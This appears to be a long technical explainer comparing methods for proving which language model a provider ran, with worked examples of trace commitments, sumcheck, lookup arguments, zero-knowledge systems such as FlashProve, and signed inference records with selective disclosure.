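Anchuri and colleagues call their guarantee other-model soundness. It applies to a provider that runs a different model and commits to the trace that model really produced. In simplified form, it requires

$$\Pr\big[\Delta\big(M(q), \tilde M(q)\big) > \delta \ \text{ and the test accepts}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is the committed model, $\tilde M$ is the substitute, $q$ is a random request, and $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two outputs are.

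They prove that two conditions are enough. The first, trace separation, is that models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different traces, except with probability $\varepsilon_{sep}$. The second is that the test detects traces this far apart, except with probability $\varepsilon_{tst}$. The total error is then at most $\varepsilon_{sep} + \varepsilon_{tst}$. They suggest 1% and 5% as example targets, which would let a substitute model pass a single check up to 6% of the time. Whether real models meet the two conditions is an empirical question.

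The guarantee doesn't cover a substitute whose outputs differ from the real model's by less than $\delta$. But a provider that wants to save money without annoying customers would choose a substitute with nearly the same outputs, such as a good quantised copy. Anchuri and colleagues warn that cheats could exploit rounding errors in quantised models, which the experiments did not include.

Full soundness would also protect against a provider that returns any answer and commits to any trace it can invent. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. The weaker guarantee still protects against a provider that switches to a clearly different, cheaper model, or to a version without safety training that refuses fewer requests.

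### How different the traces are

To test for trace separation, Anchuri and colleagues compared pairs of similar models. They took the activations that each model passes into a layer, applied the committed model's weights to both sets, and measured the difference between the results, which they call the separation value.

The researchers started with ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They trained one copy to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs. They tried 50 random paths for each picture, or 176,100 in all, and the smallest average separation for any path was 0.070. They then trained two classifiers to tell dogs from cats, using the same cat pictures but different dog pictures. The smallest average separation was 0.081, so models trained for the same task can also leave different traces.

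The language-model experiment compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta made by training the base model further. Their weights differ by about 5% on average. Across 25 token sequences, the mean separation value rose from about 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

These results support trace separation, but a verifier doesn't check the separation value, which is computed by comparing the substitute's trace with a genuine trace the verifier doesn't have. In the small network above, both models pass the same numbers into D, so the separation value there is 0, but the verifier's check fails. At F the separation value is 8, but the check passes.

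The path test would probably still catch a swap between the two Llama models, since weights that differ throughout the network should break the committed rule at most neurons. Anchuri and colleagues report that the test never failed when they compared models with very different behaviour, but one pair of language models and 25 sequences are not much evidence. A verifier would also need to choose a tolerance for rounding differences in honest runs, because the protocol as written requires an exact match at every neuron.

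### Time and proof size

Anchuri and colleagues timed their protocol and zkLLM's public code on Llama-2-7B, using the same computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. The proof size for zkLLM comes from its own paper.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 5.8 ms to commit, plus 0.007 ms per Merkle opening | 388.3 s |
| Time to verify | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

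Committing was roughly 67,000 times faster than producing a zkLLM proof, although zkLLM proves every step and hides the weights. The random-path proof is about 19 times larger than zkLLM's, and its openings reveal some weights and activations.

The proof's size comes from the number of parents. The trace for this test has 192 tables, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers. The proof includes one row from each table, or 3.1 MB at four bytes per number. Compression reduces this to 1.6 MB, and the Merkle openings add about 0.1 MB. The provider also has to send the matching weights, because the verifier holds only a commitment to them, and this roughly doubles the total.

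The verifier has to send its challenge soon after the answer, or the provider has to store the trace. At four bytes per number, this trace takes about 200 MB, presumably for only 64 tokens, while TOPLOC's digests for 64 tokens take 516 bytes. The provider can't rerun the model when a challenge arrives, because small rounding differences would change the Merkle root. The Fiat–Shamir method would remove the wait, but Anchuri and colleagues say a secure version of their protocol without a live challenge is still an open problem.

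### TensorCommitments

Baser and colleagues also commit to activations and check a sample, but they use polynomial commitments and choose which layers to check. Their system, TensorCommitments, arranges the activations in a multidimensional grid and finds a polynomial with one variable per dimension.

Take a grid of four activations, with 3 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0), 2 at (0, 1) and 6 at (1, 1). The polynomial through them is

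$$f(X,Y) = 3 - 2X - Y + 6XY$$

To prove that the value at (1, 1) is 6, the provider divides $f - 6$ by $X - 1$, and then divides the remainder by $Y - 1$:

$$f(X,Y) - 6 = (6Y - 2)(X - 1) + 5(Y - 1)$$

The equation has no remainder because 6 is the right value. Claiming 7 would leave a remainder of −1. The provider sends commitments to the two quotients, $6Y - 2$ and $5$. Without seeing the rest of the grid, the verifier checks that the equation holds at a secret point built into the public parameters.

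Finding a polynomial that fits a set of values is faster when the values are arranged in more than one dimension. For 4,096 values, it took 4.1 seconds with one variable and 0.125 seconds with a 64-by-64 grid. The likely reason is that a simple method needs about $n^2$ steps for $n$ points on a line. With a grid, the software works on one row or column at a time, so it processes 128 lines of 64 points instead of one line of 4,096. This takes 32 times fewer steps, which is close to the measured speed-up.

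The provider combines these commitments in what the paper calls a Terkle tree. It resembles a Merkle tree, but each node is a polynomial commitment to a grid of child nodes instead of a hash of two. A single 48-byte root can cover a long conversation. The paper reports that verification is up to 1,416 times faster than with a Merkle tree, but the Merkle tree in that test has 64 branches at every node. With 16.8 million entries, an opening in that tree needs 252 neighbouring hashes, while one in an ordinary two-branch tree needs only 24. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Terkle trees are faster than ordinary Merkle trees.

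### Choosing which layers to check

Some layers affect a model's output more than others. When Baser and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, Llama 2 7B was most sensitive in the second quarter of its layers and Llama 2 13B in the first. They therefore score each layer from the eigenvalues of its weights, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Layers with a few very large eigenvalues tend to affect the output most. An algorithm then picks the blocks of neighbouring layers with the highest total score, within the limit of how much the verifiers can check.

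A provider that knows the scores can work out which layers the verifier will skip. To prevent this, the verifier uses the high-scoring layers with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise picks layers at random, and it decides only after the provider has sent the root. Baser and colleagues tested this against a provider that knew the whole policy:

| Probability of using the high-scoring layers ($\gamma$) | Attacks missed | Attacks missed that changed the output |
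|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.82% | 10.62% |
| 0.5 | 35.12% | 5.38% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.98% |

Always checking the high-scoring layers missed the fewest harmful attacks in this test, but it leaves the other layers unprotected. A provider that found a damaging change in an unchecked layer could use it every time without being caught. Some random selection is therefore safer, although it missed more of the harmful attacks tested.

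Once the verifier has picked a layer, it samples $k$ activations in it. Suppose the verifier picks a given layer with probability $p$, and a fraction $\rho$ of that layer's activations are wrong by more than the permitted error. The verifier then detects the fault with a probability of at least

$$p\,\big[1 - (1-\rho)^k\big]$$

apart from a negligible chance that somebody breaks the cryptography. With $p = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, this comes to 44%. Taking more samples can't raise it above 50%, because the verifier skips the layer half the time.

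### What TensorCommitments costs and what its verifier needs

Baser and colleagues measured the overhead for Llama 2 13B on an Nvidia A100 chip. Generating 512 tokens took 10.165 seconds. The commitment and proofs took the provider another 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97% of the generation time, and nearly half of that was for finding the polynomials. Verification took 12.19 milliseconds, or 0.12%. The provider's overhead was also below 1% for three newer models, Qwen3 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B.

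They also compared detection with TOPLOC on three ways of cutting costs:

| Change to some of the model's blocks | TensorCommitments | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler approximations of the weights | 92% | 73% |
| Skipping blocks entirely | 99% | 97% |
| 4-bit arithmetic presented as 16-bit | 90% | 62% |

TOPLOC did worst when the provider approximated a block instead of removing it, probably because such a change has little effect on the final layer, the only one TOPLOC records. Ong and colleagues reported perfect accuracy for TOPLOC, but they did not test changes to only some blocks.

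A verifier using TensorCommitments doesn't need a GPU, but it needs its own copy of the model's weights, which take up 26 GB for a model with 13 billion weights at 16 bits each. To check a sampled activation, the verifier gets the inputs from the provider's commitment and recomputes the activation, accepting a small difference to allow for rounding. It doesn't have to rerun the model, but customers of a closed model can't use this method because they don't have the weights. In Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, the provider sends the few weights that the verifier needs.

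The verifier also needs 80.6 MB of public parameters from a one-time setup that Merkle trees don't require. Anyone who learned the secret numbers used to generate the parameters could open a commitment to false values, so someone trustworthy has to run the setup, or several parties have to share it.

### Checking by peers

VeriLLM (Wang et al.) uses random openings to make sure the checkers do their work. Each operator runs a segment of the model, puts the hidden states at the end of the segment into a Merkle tree, and signs the root. The signatures go on a blockchain, so an operator can't later deny or change what it reported.

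Other operators then rerun the text in one pass. Since most answers are honest, a lazy checker could approve everything. VeriLLM therefore makes each checker submit hidden states from randomly chosen positions, and a program on the blockchain compares them, allowing for rounding. Checkers must commit to their results before anyone reveals theirs, so they can't copy each other. Inference and checking requests also look the same, so an operator can't tell when it is checking and be careful only then.

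Wang and colleagues estimate the overhead of checking as the prompt's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. Their 1% figure is for a prompt that makes up a hundredth of that length. The same formula gives 50% for a prompt as long as its answer.

### Two servers and a referee

If two servers run the same model and give different answers, a referee can find the wrong one by checking a single neuron. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version of this method, called refereed delegation, for neural networks. Both servers commit to their traces, and each entry includes a hash of all the earlier ones, so if two entries match, everything before them matches too. The referee compares the middle entries, then repeats this on the half that contains the first disagreement until it finds that entry. In the small network above, this takes three rounds and leads to D. Both servers agree on A,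 B and C, so the referee applies the committed rule, gets 3, and rejects the server that reported 6. A trace with a billion entries would take about 30 rounds. The method always identifies the right answer if at least one server is honest, which is a much stronger guarantee than a random path gives. But every request has to run twice, and both servers have to do their arithmetic identically, or the search may stop at a harmless rounding difference. For a closed model, the owner would also have to give its weights to a second, independent operator.

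## The case for proving the whole inference in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof of the whole inference lets a customer check an answer from a closed model without having the weights or trusting anyone who does. The provider commits to its weights once and can then prove that the committed model produces a particular answer from the customer's prompt. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

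Song argues that the alternatives don't suit a company that is the only holder of its model. Customers of a closed service can't rerun the model, and refereed delegation needs a second operator with its own copy. A signed record comes from the company under suspicion. Secure hardware attestation requires trust in the chip maker's keys and firmware, and it doesn't extend to chips such as Google's TPUs.

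A full proof also gives more certainty about a single answer. Random openings would usually miss one bad neuron in a forged trace. A full proof covers every step, so a single wrong multiplication makes the claim false, and designers can make the chance of accepting a false claim negligible. With the Fiat–Shamir method, nobody has to send a challenge, so a customer can pass the proof to a court or regulator, which can check it years later.

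In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues make the same case for providers, who can show that they didn't switch to a smaller model while keeping their parameters private. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which model version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. Developers could also use such proofs to detect tampering by insiders.

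The main objection is cost, which depends on how the proofs work.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the work in a transformer consists of multiplying a matrix of weights by a matrix of activations. Suppose a provider claims that $WX = Y$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad X = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 7 \\ 13 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

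A verifier could repeat the whole multiplication. It is cheaper to pick a random vector $r$ and check that $W(Xr) = Yr$. With $r = (3, 2)$:

- $Xr$ is $(4 \times 3 + 1 \times 2,\ 3 \times 3 + 5 \times 2) = (14, 19)$.
- $W(Xr)$ is $(2 \times 14 + 19,\ 14 + 3 \times 19) = (47, 71)$.
- $Yr$ is $(11 \times 3 + 7 \times 2,\ 13 \times 3 + 16 \times 2) = (47, 71)$.

The two results match. If the provider had claimed 17 instead of 16, $Yr$ would have been $(47, 73)$ and the check would have failed.

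The vector has to be unpredictable, because a provider that knew the vector would be $(3, 2)$ could claim a bottom row of 15 and 13, which also gives $15 \times 3 + 13 \times 2 = 71$. When the verifier draws the entries of $r$ from about $2^{64}$ possible values, a wrong matrix passes at most about once in $2^{64}$ tries.

The check saves no work for matrices this small. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million. The check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, still requires the verifier to read every weight, so on its own it doesn't work for a closed model.

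### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about one value from each matrix. It starts by turning the matrices into polynomials. If rows and columns are numbered from 0, the three matrices above become

$$W(i,k) = 2 - i - k + 3ik$$
$$X(k,j) = 4 - k - 3j + 5kj$$
$$Y(i,j) = 11 + 2i - 4j + 7ij$$

For example, $W(1,1) = 3$ is the bottom-right weight. The polynomials also have values at points outside the matrices, such as $Y(3,2)$. If $Y$ is the correct product, then for all values of $i$ and $j$,

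$$Y(i,j) = W(i,0)\,X(0,j) + W(i,1)\,X(1,j)$$

The two parties then check this equation at a random point:

1. The verifier picks $i = 3$ and $j = 2$. The claimed $Y$ gives $Y(3,2) = 51$.
2. The provider sends the polynomial $s(k) = W(3,k)\,X(k,2)$, which is $72k^2 - 25k + 2$.
3. The verifier checks that $s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 49 = 51$.
4. The verifier picks a random $k$, say 5, and computes $s(5) = 1{,}677$.
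5. The provider now has to show that $W(3,5) \times X(5,2) = 1{,}677$. The true values are 39 and 43, and their product is 1,677.

Suppose the provider had claimed 17 instead of 16 in the corner of $Y$. Then $Y(3,2)$ would be 57, and the provider would need a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 57. It could send $72k^2 - 25k + 5$, but this gives 1,680 at $k = 5$, which doesn't match the value computed from the weights and activations. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a random $k$ almost always exposes the false one.

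Larger matrices need more rounds. Numbering 4,096 columns takes 12 binary digits, and each round replaces one digit with a random number, so there are 12 rounds. In each round the provider sends the three coefficients of a quadratic polynomial, so it sends 36 numbers for a sum with 4,096 terms.

After the last round, the verifier has one claim about the weights and one about the activations $X$. The previous layer produced those activations, so the claim about them is the starting point for a sumcheck on that layer. The parties work backwards from the answer, layer by layer, until they reach the prompt, which the verifier already knows. This layered approach is called GKR after its inventors, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Shahabi recommends it for neural networks in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*.

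Proving a matrix product this way takes the provider little computation, less than other parts of the proof. The provider already has the product and needs roughly one pass over each input matrix to prepare its messages. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, that is about 34 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to compute the product itself.

### Lookup tables for softmax and rounding

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a transformer also uses exponentials, division and rounding. Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, also sets the weight of each earlier position in every attention step. A proof system can replace the exponential with a public table and show that the provider took every value from it.

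Take a toy table of $100 \times e^x$, rounded to whole numbers:

| $x$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 \times e^x$ | 100 | 37 | 14 | 5 |

Suppose an attention step gives three positions scores of 7, 6 and 7. Subtracting the highest score leaves 0, −1 and 0, so the table gives 100, 37 and 100. These add up to 237, so the first position gets $100/237$ of the weight, or 42% rounded down.

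The provider can prove the division by multiplying. It supplies the quotient 42 and the remainder 46, and the proof shows that $42 \times 237 + 46 = 100 \times 100$ and that 46 is smaller than 237. The proof can also use a table of permitted numbers to check the second condition.

To prove that the three pairs came from the table, the provider first commits to the pairs and to how often it used each row. The verifier then picks two random numbers, say 2 and 300. The first merges each pair into one number, $x + 2y$, so the table's rows become 200, 73, 26 and 7. The second turns the comparison into a sum of fractions:

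$$\frac{1}{300-200} + \frac{1}{300-73} + \frac{1}{300-200} = \frac{2}{300-200} + \frac{1}{300-73} + \frac{0}{300-26} + \frac{0}{300-7}$$

The left side has one fraction for each value the provider used, and the right side has one for each row of the table. If the provider had used 38 instead of 37, the middle fraction on the left would have been $1/225$ and the two sides would not be equal. With large random numbers, a false pair almost never leaves the sides equal by chance, and sumcheck can prove both sums even when they have billions of terms.

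This technique is called a lookup argument. A single table can't cover every 32-bit input, but $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, so the provider can split a long input into shorter pieces, look each one up and multiply the results. Song credits zkLLM with parallel lookups and a special protocol for attention. These tables are one reason full proofs normally cover an integer version of the model.

### A commitment in place of the weights

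The sumcheck example ended with the claim that $W(3,5) = 39$. Someone with the weights could check this directly. Customers of a closed model instead rely on a polynomial commitment that the provider published beforehand. The provider proves that the committed polynomial equals 39 at $(3,5)$ without sending customers the weights.

The number 39 still gives something away. Writing the four weights as $w_1$ to $w_4$, it tells the verifier that

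$$8w_1 - 10w_2 - 12w_3 + 15w_4 = 39$$

Four different equations like this would be enough to work out all four weights. Working out a large model's billions of weights takes longer, but a provider that answers many requests would eventually reveal them. A zero-knowledge system prevents this by mixing secret random numbers into everything the provider sends. The provider commits to these numbers first, so it can't use them to cover up an error. The verifier sees only values that look random but still satisfy the checks.

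The choice of commitment affects speed and proof size. According to Song, zkLLM uses the Hyrax scheme, which relies on elliptic curves and gives small proofs. FlashProve uses hash functions, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Some blockchain networks, such as Starknet, use proofs from the same family.

Hash-based systems put data in a Merkle tree and open random entries, much like the random-path protocol, but the provider first extends the data with an error-correcting code. For example, the values 3, 5 and 9 fit the polynomial $x^2 + x + 3$, which the provider can use to calculate further values such as 15, 23 and 33. Changing one of the original values gives a different polynomial, which matches the old one at two points at most. If the provider extends the list to 300 entries, at least 298 of them change,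 so a few random openings are very likely to reveal an error in even one original value.

### Proving one layer at a time

Proving a large model's whole inference in a single proof takes a lot of memory. *NanoZK* instead proves each layer separately and joins the proofs with commitments to the activations between layers. Each proof shows that a layer with the committed weights turns the activations in one commitment into those in the next.

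The small network from the random-path example shows why the joins matter. It has inputs 2 and 1, and its three layers produce 3, 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 7. The provider commits to the activations after the first and second layers and makes three proofs:

- The first proof runs from the public inputs to the commitment to 3, 1 and 2.
- The second runs from that commitment to the commitment to 3 and 4.
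- The third runs from the commitment to 3 and 4 to the answer, G.

A provider that wanted the answer F could give a valid third proof starting from 6 and 2, the substitute model's activations. But that proof would need a commitment to 6 and 2, while the second proof ends at a commitment to 3 and 4. The verifier can detect the mismatch by comparing the two commitments, without seeing the activations.

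Different machines can prove different layers at the same time. But the provider has to commit to the activations at every boundary between layers, and the number of proofs grows with the number of layers.

Separate proofs also let a provider prove only some layers. Song describes one such system, SLP, which isn't zero-knowledge. It commits to the activations between all 163 blocks of Llama 2 70B and then proves five of the blocks in 1,259 seconds. At that rate, proving all 163 would take more than 11 hours. SLP chooses three of the five blocks at random, so it would catch a fault in one particular block only about 2% of the time.

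### How far the cost has fallen

Early systems took about an hour to produce a proof for even a tiny language model. According to Song, ZKML needed 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. zkGPT later proved GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds, and *Sable* reports that it used a 16-core processor.

zkLLM brought proofs to models with billions of weights in 2024, but *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) still called speed the biggest problem for proofs of large models. It suggested proving only a small draft model, 20 to 50 times smaller than the real one. DeepProve, from the company Lagrange, covers the full path from the prompt to the choice of the next token. The documentation for *DeepProve* lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 among the models it can prove, using sumcheck and lookups.

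The table compares zkLLM with three later systems. The figures for VerInf and Attestable come from Infobae's description of Anthropic's technical report. Attestable is a start-up that announced its system and $20 million of funding in August 2026. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
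|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | One A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens, or 2.6 tokens/s | 183 kB for the 7B model | 2.36 s for the 7B model |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | – | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or 0.02 tokens/s | – | – |
| Attestable (2026) | A different model | One H100 | 53 to 77 tokens/s | – | – |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One H100 | About 110 tokens/s | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s |

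FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster than VerInf on the same model. It is about 43 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model with 30 times as many weights. However, that larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts and uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

*Sable* compares the systems more fairly by dividing proving time by both the number of tokens and the number of weights in use. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight per token, and FlashProve takes 0.56. This is a 54-fold improvement in about two years, though some of it comes from a newer chip.

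Proof size, however, has increased. FlashProve's proofs are about 100 times larger than zkLLM's, mainly because hash-based proofs have to include many Merkle openings. A customer would download nearly 19 MB to check a few kilobytes of text.

Attestable has lower throughput than FlashProve but accepts up to 16,000 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 1,024. It uses integer arithmetic for matrix products. noze reports that Attestable describes both the token limit and the integer arithmetic as temporary. Attestable hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't yet run the two systems on the same model.

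### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve shows that full proofs can scale to models as large as those companies sell. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced it on 2 November. The company's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Roy Rinberg, the first author, also worked on DiFR, which checks answers by rerunning the model.

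A FlashProve proof shows that the provider knows weights that match the published commitment, and that the integer version of the model with those weights selects the stated tokens after the stated text. The decoding rule must be deterministic, which Song reports means either greedy decoding or random draws from a fixed seed. The proof hides the weights, but the verifier needs the prompt and the answer, and the model's architecture is public.

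The number of tokens the proof covers depends on how the provider uses it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request. For a 300-token answer, such a proof shows that the model would choose one of the tokens after the text before it, but another program could have written the other 299.

The researchers also tested proofs that check every token of the reply and measured no difference in speed, probably because the proof has to cover the activations at all positions anyway. Checking another token then adds only the final scoring step. A customer who wants to know where a whole answer came from should therefore insist on a proof that checks every token, since it adds almost no work for the provider.

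The tests used an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick with public 4-bit weights. Anthropic's prototype works only with mixture-of-experts models, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A commercial system prompt alone can be longer than that.

Song points out that FlashProve and earlier full proofs also don't handle hidden system prompts or hidden reasoning, the text that some models generate before their visible answer. Both affect the answer, so a provider using FlashProve would have to show them to the verifier. This is a serious gap for a closed commercial service, because the provider may want to protect its instructions almost as much as its weights. Song's own design hides the text inside the proof, which FlashProve doesn't yet do.

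Anthropic has published the prover, two verifiers and a protocol specification under an open-source licence, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One verifier is fast C++ code for everyday use. The other is a slow reference version in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The team doesn't promise that the code and the formal protocol match exactly. Ticong reports that FlashProve is described in its repository as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its Claude services.

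### How FlashProve runs

The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, so it adds almost no time to each proof. One H100 would take nearly five years to prove that many requests at full length.

The provider can answer customers as usual and make the proofs later. The prover processes all the tokens of an answer together, as in prefill. A 400-billion-weight model is too large for a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, so the prover keeps the weights in about 290 GB of ordinary memory and sends them to the card one layer-sized piece at a time. The amount of work depends mainly on the 17 billion weights used for each token, so a mixture of experts suits this design.

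The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof for each request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds on one. The small difference suggests that most of the checking must happen in sequence, so more threads wouldn't help much. A 17-second wait is acceptable for an audit or a dispute, but few people would tolerate it for every message in a conversation.

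### Where the remaining cost lies

Anthropic compared FlashProve's proving time with the time needed to process the same texts in vLLM, a widely used model-serving program, using 8-bit arithmetic on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time across the runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

This comparison is with prompt processing. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating an answer takes three to five times as much GPU time per token as processing a prompt. If so, proving an answer takes roughly 14 to 31 times as much GPU time as generating it. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, proving at FlashProve's speed costs about $7.60 per million tokens. That covers only the GPU, and the customer would pay it for tokens in both the prompt and the answer.

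The speed at different batch sizes, which Razzaq quotes from Anthropic's performance guide, gives some idea of where the time goes. The times in the last column follow from the speeds, with 1,024 tokens in each request:

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s |

(Anthropic considers a batch of 64 unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.)

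These times fit a fixed time of roughly 50 seconds per batch plus about 7 seconds per request. The prover probably spends the fixed part moving the weights through the card and proving things about them, which it does once per batch. This part accounts for most of the time with a single request, but less than a quarter with 24. Larger batches can therefore save only a little more time per request.

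The other 7 seconds are harder to remove. The 72-fold overhead suggests that ordinary processing of a 1,024-token prompt takes about 0.13 seconds of GPU time, so the proving work specific to each request would take more than 50 times as long even without the fixed work. Sumcheck proves matrix products quickly, so most of the 7 seconds probably goes into committing to the activations and proving the lookups. Every rounding step needs a lookup, and inference involves constant rounding. Graphics cards are also built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact remainders after division by large primes.

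Longer texts would make the problem worse. Each position in a text attends to all the earlier ones, so 1,024 tokens give about half a million pairs for each attention calculation, while 16,384 tokens give about 134 million. Softmax needs at least one lookup for each pair. *Sable* notes that attention is a small part of FlashProve's work at 1,024 tokens, so its speed at that length is weak evidence of its speed on a conversation 16 times as long.

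### Proving only some of the answers

A provider could publish a hash of each request and answer, then prove only the answers that a customer disputes or an auditor picks at random. Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers so that proving costs less in total than serving the model. At FlashProve's overhead, proving 1% would add about 70% to 95% to the GPU time for prompt processing, but a much smaller percentage to the total GPU time for generating answers.

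As with activation digests, checking a small random sample of answers is enough to catch a provider that cheats often. With zero-knowledge proofs, though, the auditor doesn't need the weights, and a customer can demand proof of one particular answer. The provider can produce that proof only if the answer it served matches the output of the integer version of the model, which ordinary floating-point inference doesn't guarantee.

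## The case for signed records with selective disclosure

A signed inference record is a short statement of facts about one request, such as the model, the time and the settings. The provider signs it and sends it with the answer. The record doesn't prove that the arithmetic was done correctly, but many disputes don't depend on that.

Suppose a customer complains that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in March, and the company replies that the screenshot is fake. The two sides need to know who sent which text, when, and which version of the model produced it. The company's signature on a hash of the text settles whether it sent the text, because nobody else could have made the signature. A zero-knowledge proof that the model would give that answer doesn't show that the company sent it.

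Providers could also start issuing records now. Hashing and signing take well under a millisecond, whatever the model's size or number format, so they don't need an integer version of the model.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) makes a similar case for AI agents, which are language models that call other software. The software that runs a tool signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, and the number of results. If the model then reports five search results and the receipt lists three, the mismatch exposes the error. Receipts work well there because the software that signs them is separate from the model being checked, whereas a provider that signs an inference record is making a statement about itself.

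### What goes into a record

A useful record might have seven fields:

| Field | What the provider writes there | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model commitment | The published identifier of the weights | Which model the provider says it used |
| Time | When the answer was finished | Which policies and model versions applied |
| Request hash | A hash of the exact request | What the customer asked |
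| Output hash | A hash of the exact answer | What the provider sent back |
| Settings | Temperature, cut-offs, number format and a commitment to the seed | How the software chose the tokens |
| Hidden-prompt hash | A salted hash of the hidden instructions | Whether the instructions changed |
| Activation digest | A short summary of activations, such as TOPLOC's | Whether a later rerun matches |

The provider should keep the salt for the hidden prompt to itself. Otherwise, a customer who found a supposed copy of the prompt online could hash it and learn whether it was genuine.

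The closest thing to a standard format is *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a July 2026 proposal to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. It defines a receipt, typically under 1 KB, with 16 required fields, including the time and hashes of the model, request and response. Sampling settings and a separate hash of the system prompt are only candidates for a later version.

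The definition of each hash matters. For example, Tsyrulnikov points out that software reformats the text before the model processes it, so the request hash may cover different bytes from the model's input.

### Hiding five fields and showing two

To make selective disclosure possible, the provider hashes each field with its own random salt and signs the list of hashes.

The toy hash from the Merkle tree example, $H(a,b)$, is the remainder when $17a + 31b + 5$ is divided by 101. In this record, the time is 14:00 and the settings field stands for a temperature of 0.7. The other values stand for much longer strings.

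| Field | Value | Salt | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model commitment | 42 | 13 | 11 |
| Time | 14 | 57 | 91 |
| Request hash | 63 | 22 | 41 |
| Output hash | 27 | 80 | 15 |
| Settings | 7 | 36 | 28 |
| Hidden-prompt hash | 88 | 71 | 66 |
| Activation digest | 35 | 9 | 71 |

1. The provider combines the seven hashes into one. It starts with $H(11,91) = 84$, then computes $H(84,41) = 78$, and continues down the list until it reaches 90.
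2. It signs 90. In a toy version of the RSA signature method, the private key is 103 and the public key is the pair 7 and 143. The signature is the remainder when $90^{103}$ is divided by 143, which is 129.
3. It sends the customer the values, the salts, the hashes and the signature.
4. Later, the customer wants to show an auditor only the model and the time. The customer sends the seven hashes, the signature, the value 42 with salt 13, and the value 14 with salt 57.
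5. The auditor computes $H(42,13) = 11$ and $H(14,57) = 91$, which match the list. Combining the seven hashes gives 90. Dividing $129^7$ by 143 also leaves 90, so the signature is valid.

If the customer had claimed the time was 15:00, the auditor would have computed $H(15,57) = 7$ instead of 91 and rejected the claim. The salts keep the auditor from working out the other five fields.

A record that shows only the model and the time can help establish that a company was still serving an old model on a certain date. In a dispute about a particular answer, the customer also has to reveal the output hash, and the auditor has to check the text against it.

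A customer who chooses which fields to reveal could mislead an auditor by leaving out an inconvenient setting. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which fields it needs and reject any record that doesn't show them.

### Which format to use

W3C, the organisation that sets standards for the web, publishes Verifiable Credentials, a general format for signed statements. According to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*, W3C approved the format's data model as a full standard along with six other specifications. van der Hiel of W3C explains that the holder of a credential can show only part of it or combine several credentials. The format works with several signature methods, and the method chosen determines what the holder can hide.

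SD-JWT is a signed-data format that uses the method in the example. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, recommend 128 random bits for each salt. They also include the field's name in the hash, which hides the name and stops anyone from presenting one field as another. The provider can add decoy hashes to hide how many fields the record has.

The main weakness of SD-JWT is linkability. If a customer shows the model to one auditor and the settings to another, both auditors receive the same signature and list of hashes, so they can tell that they have the same record and combine what they know. Fett and colleagues suggest issuing several copies with new salts, so that the customer can use each copy once. The provider also has to round or randomise the times, because an exact time would link the copies.

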